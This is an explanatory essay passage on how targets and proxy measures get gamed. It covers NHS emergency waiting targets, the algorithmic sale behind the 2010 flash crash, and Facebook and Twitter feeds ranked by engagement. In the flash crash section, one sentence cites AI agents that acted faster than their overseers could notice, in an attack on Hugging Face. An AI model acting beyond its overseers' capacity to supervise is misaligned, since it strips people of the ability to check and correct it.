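*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the government's approach "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production targets. It collected evidence that hospitals gamed the emergency targets in several ways. Patient departures peaked at four hours after arrival. In surveys, doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring performance. Some patients had to wait in ambulances until the hospital was confident it could deal with them in time, which may have kept those ambulances from other emergencies. A separate target limited the wait for a bed to 12 hours, and hospital staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

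The official figures also looked better than patients' accounts. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said so. Patients may not time their visits exactly, but a gap of 19 percentage points is large. The survey figure had also improved, from 69% two years earlier. Official auditors found that the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, although more people were using the service.

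The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe came from a different target, for new patients at eye clinics. A major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how far gaming had offset the improvements in the NHS, because nobody systematically audited the data.

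Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the effects of the four-hour target using data from all 155 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. They looked for gaming and for effort substitution, in which staff neglect whatever the target leaves out. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects that critics had predicted. This does not contradict the examples that Bevan and Hood collected, because a tactic that some hospitals use can be too rare or too mild to show up in national data.

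### How the spike reveals the target's effect

The target's effect on patients is hard to measure because the government introduced it everywhere at once, which left no hospitals for comparison, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits beforehand. Gruber and colleagues instead used the spike in departures just before four hours, which they studied in records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit. Data from a large Californian hospital show no such spike.

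Gruber and colleagues counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval after arrival. They assumed that the limit affected only departures within a certain range around four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside that range and used it to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval within the range without the limit. The resulting distribution is called the counterfactual distribution.

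The range starts at three hours, because the counts visibly change there. It ends at 400 minutes, a point found by trial, where the surplus of departures before four hours equals the shortfall after it. The two must match because the limit makes some patients leave earlier but does not add any patients.

Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward raises the death rate among those who leave before four hours, even if nobody's chances change. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. They wanted to isolate what they call the distortion effect, which is the change in what happens to the same patients, for better or worse. To do so, they calculated the death rate that the change in composition would produce by itself:

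expected death rate = ρ × d₁ + (1 − ρ) × d₂.

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving between three and four hours who would have left then anyway, and d₁ is their death rate without the limit. The remaining patients left earlier because of the limit, and d₂ is the death rate they would have had without it. Gruber and colleagues took ρ from the counterfactual distribution of waits, and both death rates from a similar curve fitted to the death rates of patients with different lengths of stay. The distortion effect is the observed death rate minus the expected one.

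Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 patients leave between three and four hours, and the curve implies that 600 of them would have left in that hour without the limit. If 2% of those 600 and 4% of the other 400 would have died without the limit, the expected number of deaths is 12 + 16 = 28. If 24 patients die, the limit has prevented four deaths. Comparing the observed death rate of 2.4% with the 2% for ordinary patients in that hour would lead to the wrong conclusion that the limit had caused deaths.

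### Shorter waits, more admissions and fewer deaths

The limit shortened stays by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients within the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those who left within four hours but would have stayed past four hours without it. The average reduction across all emergency patients was seven minutes. The other main results are for patients who left between three and four hours after arriving.

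| Outcome | Expected without the distortion effect | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 37.9% | +4.6 points (12%) |
| Discharged | 47.2% | −3.3 points (7%) |
| Tests in the emergency department | 2.37 per patient | +0.11 (5%) |
| Payments for inpatient care over 30 days | $2,414 per patient | +$126 (5%) |
| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points (14%) |
| Died within 90 days | 4.8% | −0.4 points (8%) |
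| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points (3%) |

The headline results are the same in the version of *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye published in 2023.

Many of the extra admissions seem to have served mainly to end the wait measured by the target. Admitted patients stayed 5.4 days on average. If the extra patients had stayed that long, the average time in hospital for all patients in the table would have risen by about a quarter of a day. The estimated rise was 0.035 of a day, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the number of inpatient procedures did not rise either. Gruber and colleagues call these admissions "placeholders". The government still paid for them, because hospitals receive a fixed payment for each type of treatment.

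The effect on deaths is large, but the evidence is weaker at one year than at 30 days because the one-year estimate is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero. Gruber and colleagues calculate that 17,800 patients survived for at least 30 days in 2012–13 because of the target. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, which cites the smaller one-year effect, estimates that about 15,000 deaths were avoided.

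Dividing the extra cost of $129 per patient, which includes emergency care, by the 0.3-percentage-point fall in deaths gives about $43,000 for each year of life gained. This assumes that each survivor gains exactly one year and needs no further care. British health economists at the time considered about $28,000 to $42,000 per year of life reasonable, so the target was roughly worth its cost by this calculation. The true cost was probably lower, because the placeholder patients used less care than the government paid for.

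Extra admissions could in principle have saved these lives, since patients on a ward are under observation. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing patients for whom the target had different effects. Across 36 diagnoses, patients with more severe conditions had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger rise in admissions, and their deaths fell more. They then compared days when the wards were more or less crowded. On crowded days hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but waits and deaths fell by about as much as on quiet days. In both comparisons, deaths fell in line with waiting times rather than with the rise in admissions.

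The causes of death fit this explanation. The death rate fell most for patients with blood poisoning, strokes and other vascular problems, for whom quick treatment matters, while deaths from cancer did not fall significantly. Nearly half of the time saved came from shorter waits before treatment, and most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the emergency department, which let admitted patients see a specialist sooner. Because emergency doctors often cannot tell at first which patients have a dangerous condition, a limit that applies to almost everyone also speeds up care for patients whose condition they have not yet recognised. Gruber and colleagues call this evidence "highly suggestive" and not proof, because severe and mild cases differ in other ways too.

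### Which patients did the target move?

The estimate assumes that the patients staff moved forward were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer than four hours. A small departure from this assumption could change the estimate greatly. In the invented example, if staff had picked healthier patients, whose death rate would have been 3% instead of 4%, the expected number of deaths would be 12 + 12 = 24. That equals the observed number, so the estimated number of lives saved would be zero.

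Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption by applying their method to things that a hospital cannot change, such as a patient's age, where it should find no effect. It found none on age or arrival by ambulance, but the moved patients were slightly more likely to be women, and their records of past illness were about 4% worse than expected. If staff did favour sicker patients, the true fall in deaths would be larger than the estimate. When the researchers combined these characteristics into a predicted risk of death, they found no significant difference.

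These tests can only detect selection that appears in the records. The recorded characteristics explain about 6% of the variation in deaths. Such figures are usually low for rare events, but doctors can see much about a patient that is not in the data. Gruber and colleagues reply that staff had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at any time and about as many doctors on duty. The cancer result is also evidence against selection, because deaths from cancer should have appeared to fall along with the others if staff had simply moved the healthiest patients forward.

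The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who would have left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues found that doctors did neglect new arrivals to deal with people close to the limit, but only when the new arrivals were likely to stay longer than three hours. Moving the start of the range by up to 20 minutes either way made little difference to the results.

False records could have produced the spike without any real change in waits. Staff who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and a check of those digits suggested that English hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. New Zealand set a six-hour target in 2009 and, unlike England, has data from before its policy. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals there. In 2009 only one hospital had a spike, and it had begun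 its own six-hour target a year early. By 2012 all four had spikes. Some of the recorded times were clearly false. About 10% of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should have been exactly 360, but at one hospital the figure reached 24%.

The data lack English records from before 2004, so nobody can use them to calculate the full effect of introducing the target. The estimate compares hospitals as they were in 2011–13 with the same hospitals without the four-hour limit, keeping their staff, software and funding unchanged. It therefore leaves out any benefit from staff and systems that hospitals added because of the target. It also leaves out harm to people outside the emergency department, such as patients whose operations were cancelled.

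### Gaming and net harm

The spike in departures just before four hours shows that hospitals responded to the limit, but not whether patients were better or worse off. A doctor who sees a stroke patient sooner adds to the spike, and so does one who admits a patient only to stop the clock. Staff motives don't show whether patients benefited either. A Wells Fargo customer gained nothing from an account that a banker opened to meet a sales goal, but a patient whom staff hurry through only to avoid a fine still reaches the specialist earlier.

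A target does net harm if the damage from gaming it exceeds the good it does, and judging this requires evidence about the goal itself. For the four-hour target, that evidence is the death rate, which suggests a net benefit. At the eye clinic, staff reports of harmed patients suggested net harm, even though the waiting-time figures had improved there too. A target that does more good than harm can still waste money, as the four-hour target did through placeholder admissions.

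Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming in New Zealand increased after the real improvements had been made, as hospitals added short-stay units where staff could put patients who were about to exceed the limit. They attributed high levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to the motives of front-line staff, and recommended independent checks of the recorded times.

Three years after documenting the English gaming with Hood, Gwyn Bevan defended targets in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), arguing that they had brought real improvements in care. In the opposing article, James Gubb of the think tank Civitas argued that the worst problems in health care were cultural and organisational, such as poor communication and teamwork, and that targets had made them worse. The later findings on deaths favour Bevan on the four-hour target, but they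 do not rule out the kind of damage Gubb described, which would be much harder to measure.

### The target in 2026

The 95% standard remains in force, but the NHS has not met it for a full year since 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that 74.9% of patients left within four hours in 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8% in 2022–23. (A&E, or accident and emergency, is the British name for an emergency department.) At major departments, which treat the most serious cases, the figure was 60.9%. NHS England, the body that runs the service, has set lower interim targets since 2023. It aimed for 78% in March 2026 and reached 77.1%, according to NHS Providers, and it now aims for 85% by 2028–29.

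The government once seemed likely to abandon the four-hour limit. An NHS England review had proposed several new measures, including time to treatment for severe cases and average wait for all patients. The Institute for Fiscal Studies warned in 2020 that separate limits for particular diagnoses might fail patients who are hard to diagnose and could tempt hospitals to manipulate the diagnoses they record. Ministers later dropped the plan, according to HSJ's *Ministers ditch NHS England's A&E target review*.

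Hospitals' difficulties now lie largely outside the emergency department. The National Audit Office found that average bed occupancy had risen from 87% to 92% since 2011–12, and that 14.2% of hospital stays in 2025–26 involved a delay in sending home a patient well enough to leave. Emergency staff cannot admit a patient to a bed that someone else still occupies, however strong their incentives. The estimates of lives saved come from 2011–13, when most hospitals were meeting the target, and may not apply to hospitals that miss it by so much.

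About 10% of patients now spend 12 hours or more in an emergency department, up from around 3% before the COVID-19 pandemic. The National Audit Office estimates that more than 500,000 patients waited longer than 24 hours in 2025. In the four-hour figures, each of them counts the same as a patient who stayed four hours and one minute.

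## The automated sale behind the 2010 flash crash

Bankers and hospital staff gamed their targets to protect their jobs. On 6 May 2010 an American fund company used a computer program to carry out a large sale. The program had no such motive and could not learn, so any harm it did came from following its one fixed rule, not from trying to game it.

That afternoon US share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together and published their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report's summary, reprinted in edited form in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash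 crash* (2010), puts the sale at the centre of the crash.

### The order and its rule

The regulators did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Selling E-minis pays off when the index falls, so a fund can sell them to offset losses on its shares while keeping the shares. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said its managers feared Europe's debt crisis would spread to the United States and "decided to reduce the funds' equity exposure quickly".

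So the fund did want speed, and presumably also a decent price, because selling at the bottom of a crash gives little protection. To get that price, a large seller needs liquidity, meaning enough people willing to buy near the current price. The program instead relied on trading volume, the number of contracts that change hands. It placed sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's volume, with no condition on price or time.

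This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, because a busy market usually has enough buyers for a seller who makes up 9% of the trading. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the orders as designed to "dynamically adapt to market liquidity". But volume includes every purchase, whether the buyer keeps the contract for a month or for half a second.

The same fund had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months. That time it combined manual trading with several programs based on price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the whole order in about 20 minutes, an average of about 3,750 contracts a minute, compared with fewer than 250 in the earlier sale.

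### How the rule speeds itself up

Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. In its first minute the program sells 9% of that, or 900 contracts. If investors buy them all and keep them, total volume rises to 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute. If dealers buy them and quickly resell them to other dealers, each contract adds several trades to the volume. Let k be the number of times each contract changes hands within the minute, including the program's own sale. Then

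volume this minute = 10,000 + k × 0.09 × volume last minute.

The program's sales per minute depend heavily on k.

| Minute | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

When k is 1, sales settle at about 989 a minute, and when k is 5, they settle at about 1,636. Once k passes 1/0.09, or about 11, sales keep rising. No additional investors enter the market in any of these cases. A limit on contracts per minute would stop the acceleration, and so would an instruction to wait if the price fell too far.

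### From 2:32 to 2:51

The main buyers of the program's early orders were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and hold little at any one time. Other buyers included investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and simultaneously sold the equivalent shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

| Time | Events in the E-mini market |
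|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts. Standing buy orders have already shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion |
| Before 2:41 | High-frequency traders build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to the end of 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 in all. The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more. The price drops a further 1.7%, and standing buy orders shrink to about $58 million |
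| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The program completes its order |

The regulators called the trading just before the pause a "hot potato" effect because fast traders kept passing the same contracts among themselves. Volume rose sharply even as buyers withdrew. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier sales.

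These totals don't show how many times each of the program's contracts changed hands, so they can't be used to calculate the real value of k. Some of the volume also came from people selling because of the news from Europe. The rule would have sped up the program's selling in response to volume from either source. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, the failure was partly extremal, because volume stopped indicating liquidity under stress, and partly causal, because the program's own sales raised the volume.

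Human supervision could do little at this speed. The price took only four and a half minutes from 2:41 to reach its low, and anyone watching had that long to decide whether the fall reflected real news, a data error or the program's own selling. AI agents that act faster than their overseers notice, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face, are similarly hard to supervise.

### The five-second pause

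An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic stopped the fall. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level, so one sale can set off the next. Stop Logic guards against these chains. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that it took effect when such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

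The program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, at well over twice its earlier rate, while the price was rising. The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to come back. This is only one case, and bargain hunters might have appeared at that price anyway, but the price began to rise as soon as trading resumed.

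Pauses had a different effect in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms' systems halted automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to check whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", token prices that dealers post far from the market to satisfy a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

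A firm that pauses its own trading protects itself but leaves the market with one fewer buyer, whereas a market-wide pause by the exchange means nobody has to trade while buyers are away. The new rules followed the exchange's example. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt, across all US markets, in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% in five minutes. In September it extended the halts to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some exchange-traded funds, and approved clearer rules for cancelling mistaken trades. Regulators were also considering price bands, which block trades outside a set range and let the rest continue, and the SEC approved such a system in 2012.

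All these safeguards respond to prices, so they work without anyone knowing who is selling or why, but they leave the seller free to use the same rule again. They also covered only some markets, and Kirilenko and colleagues mention a similar event in US government bonds in October 2014.

### Was the order large enough to matter?

CME Group objected to blaming the sale. It pointed out that the sale's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the order was executed while prices were rising. The exchange was defending its own market, but its figures are consistent with the regulators' account.

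Those percentages are shares of volume, though, which was the misleading number in the first place. A better comparison is with the contracts that investors sold and did not buy back. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who were buying bought only about 50,000 net. The program's 35,000 made up around 40% of that net selling and exceeded the shortfall of 30,000. If everyone else had behaved the same without it, buying and selling by investors would have roughly balanced.

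The program based its orders on 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume could fall below 5% even when it was following that rule. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9% of the first minute's volume would be 4.5% of the second's.

CME Group is still right that the order alone cannot explain the crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated how far a sale of this size should move the price, using a formula they had fitted to about 400,000 orders in US shares. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. The formula leaves out how fast the seller sells and how fragile the market is, so these and any other omitted factors must account for the difference of about 4.5 percentage points.

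Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that speed magnified the fall, and their other cases give this some support. In 1987, prices fell by 22% as the investor George Soros sold rapidly, whereas the formula predicts a fall of about 6%. In 1929, when people tried to spread forced sales over several weeks, prices fell by 25% instead of the predicted 46%. These crashes are too few, and their markets too different, to estimate the effect of speed. The fund's five-hour sale doesn't provide an estimate either, because people and price-sensitive programs had a part in it.

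Kirilenko and colleagues offer a reason why the speed of the sale should matter. They examined every E-mini account on 6 May and the three days before, and picked out those that traded steadily while holding few contracts, classing the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups combined never held more than 6,000, which is 8% of the fund's order. The rest of the order had to go to buyers who would keep the contracts for longer, and more of those buyers can arrive over five hours than in 20 minutes.

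The same study tested whether the fast traders had changed their behaviour in the crash. It compared, second by second, how their holdings moved with prices during the fall and on earlier days, and found no significant change, although the slower market makers did behave differently. Even on normal days, the fast traders often sold just before the price ticked down. They made 55% of the sales that hit standing buy orders immediately before such a drop, compared with 34% at other times. On this evidence, the fastest traders' usual habits and an unusually hurried seller could have produced the crash without a malfunction or panic among those traders. However, the study does not establish whether changes in holdings caused changes in prices or the reverse. It is also not fully independent of the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of it.

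Menkveld and Yueshen, in an article also called *The Flash Crash*, place more emphasis on the role of arbitrageurs. These traders normally connect the markets, so someone selling E-minis can in effect reach buyers of shares too. If that connection broke down, as their evidence suggests, the fund could sell only to buyers in the E-mini market, which they show can be extremely costly for a large seller. On their account, volume was an even worse guide to how much the fund could safely sell. They also found that half of the fund's sell orders were limit orders, which specify a minimum price. Individual orders could therefore be sensitive to price even though the overall rate of selling was not.

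### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015 the authorities named a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders for E-minis and meant to cancel them, a practice called spoofing. Hedgeweek describes four to six exceptionally large sell orders at a time, each one price step from the next. Other traders took them as a sign of heavy selling to come, the price fell, and Sarao traded at the artificial price. According to National Law Review's *Flash Crash Derivatives Trader Navinder Singh Sarao Settles Spoofing Case*, he left the program running for more than two hours on 6 May 2010.

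Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. The CFTC (2016) announced a civil court order that made him give up $12.9 million in profits, pay a $25.7 million penalty and stop trading permanently. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his help in catching other market cheats.

Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he deceived the market for years, but not how much of the crash he caused. National Law Review reports that the court order held that his program "helped spark" the crash, while the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed". After his arrest, CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

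If Sarao's part was large, the fund's program was less to blame, and the crash involved deliberate cheating after all. But the program's rule was still weak. Orders that Sarao cancelled never became trades, so they added nothing directly to the volume that set the program's pace. They could still frighten off buyers, and the program had no instruction to slow down when buyers left.

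## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Unlike the program behind the flash crash, the software that orders a social media feed learns from past behaviour to predict what each user will do next. But it also depends on a measure, in this case engagement, which includes liking, sharing, commenting on or lingering over a post. Engagement does not reliably show what people want to see.

### How a ranked feed works

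When someone opens a ranked feed, the software estimates the chance that they will like each available post, the chance that they will comment on it, the chance that they will share it, and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

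The software learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights. Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or an article attacking a politician, with these invented probabilities for each.

| Action | Photo | Article | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 2% | 6% | 1 | 5 |
| Comment | 1% | 4% | 1 | 30 |

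With equal weights, the photo ranks first, scoring 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.33 against the article's 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.15. Although nothing about the user has changed, the unequal weights put the article first, with a score of 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.55 against the photo's 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70.

### Facebook's 2018 change

The unequal weights in the example are Facebook's, or close to them. In January 2018 the company announced a new ranking for its News Feed. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) said the aim was "connecting with people" and less "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. At the end of that month, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had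 cut time on Facebook by roughly 5%.

Facebook also had a less publicised motive. Internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017. People were also posting less about their own lives, and staff feared users might eventually leave. The company's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare that included one. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

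By the company's business measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users surveyed by Facebook that summer said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

The ranking software could only choose among existing posts, but publishers and politicians could write new ones to suit the formula. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successes, a list of things that white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints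 from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change in ranking.

Facebook's data scientists blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, where they found an unusual amount of misinformation, toxicity and violent content. Some people also gamed the formula more crudely. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that a comment containing only a full stop had counted for as much as 15 likes.

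### How Facebook revised the weights

Merrill and Oremus also used internal documents to trace how much weight Facebook gave the emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") that it had added to the like button.

| Date | Value of a reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 for each of the five |
| 2018 | 4 for each of the five |
| 2020 | 1.5 for each of the five |
| September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" and "sad" |

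In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and on toxic or low-quality posts about politics and health. Staff proposed giving the reactions different values, but at the last minute the company decided against a worldwide change. Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although each click made Facebook show more posts of the same kind.

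Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the newspaper's emphasis on anger, since all the new reactions had carried the same weight. Angry reactions were also relatively rare, at about 429 million a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. With five points per reaction and one per like, anger contributed about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. Angry reactions therefore had little effect on the feed as a whole and mainly affected the posts that attracted them.

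Comments and reshares earned up to six times as many points. If every reaction to the article in the example is "angry", at zero points, and every reaction to the photo is "love", at two points, the article scores 1.25 and the photo 0.64, so the article still ranks higher. Even so, after Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

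Changes to comments and reshares met more resistance. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked posts higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on them or share them again. Early tests showed that weakening it reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

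Stepanov later helped to announce a partial reversal. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) wrote that some engagement signals were better than others at showing which posts people valued, and that Facebook was testing a lower weight for predicted comments and shares on political posts. The company applied this change worldwide in July 2022, and in April 2023 it said it was giving more weight to user surveys about which posts were informative or worth people's time. It changed its approach to political content again in January 2025.

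Reports on the results conflict. Facebook said that people in its tests saw less content they did not find valuable. Social Media Today, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that users disliked the change, that complaints about misinformation rose, and that views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less.

### Facebook's system and Facebook's users

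Facebook had one alignment gap with its ranking system and another with its users. The weight given to angry reactions was mainly an example of the first, because it promoted posts that Facebook's moderators were trying to limit, and removing it did not reduce activity. The company also tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a small number reached a billion and would still top the feed after being halved. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites Facebook's changing metrics as an example of how little control engineers have over such outcomes.

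Zuckerberg's condition for weakening downstream MSI points to a gap between the company's interests and those of its users. Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from selling users' attention to advertisers, so the company had a reason to protect engagement even where its staff had found harm. A ranking system that did exactly what Facebook wanted could still serve users badly. The interests do overlap, because people will probably leave an app that is bad for them, as an employee said in a training video. Surrogation may also have played a part. Facebook introduced MSI as a sign of valuable contact between people, but two years later proposals to improve the feed had to avoid lowering it.

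### Why behaviour is poor evidence of what people want

Even a platform designed only to make its users happy would have to work out what makes them happy, mostly from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this problem to that of a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

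The model splits the user into an impulsive self ("system 1") and a thoughtful self ("system 2"), and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through posts or videos one at a time, and four numbers determine the result.

- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
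- q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self wants to continue.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The thoughtful self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. So

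expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the thoughtful self does not open the app. The results below use v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
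| Too moreish | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

When a user's visits grow from 10 items to 14, the platform cannot tell whether the user's gain has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement climbs until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". A well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that re-ranks posts by the user's activity, would have the same difficulty telling whether the user benefits.

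Engagement can still be a useful measure. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, in which case engagement and the user's welfare rise together up to a point. Their model shows that the two can diverge, but not how often they do. It is also debatable whether the thoughtful self is always right. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because people may give answers that make them look good. Survey answers are therefore an imperfect measure too, as are the approval ratings that developers use to train chatbots.

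### What Twitter users said they preferred

Milli and colleagues checked whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The newest-first list reflects whom people choose to follow, so comparing the two lists helps separate the ranking's effect from those choices. The ranked tweets differed from the newest ones in the following ways.

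| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the newest-first list. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, as the model of inconsistent preferences would predict if political tweets make people want to read more. The differences in preference are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

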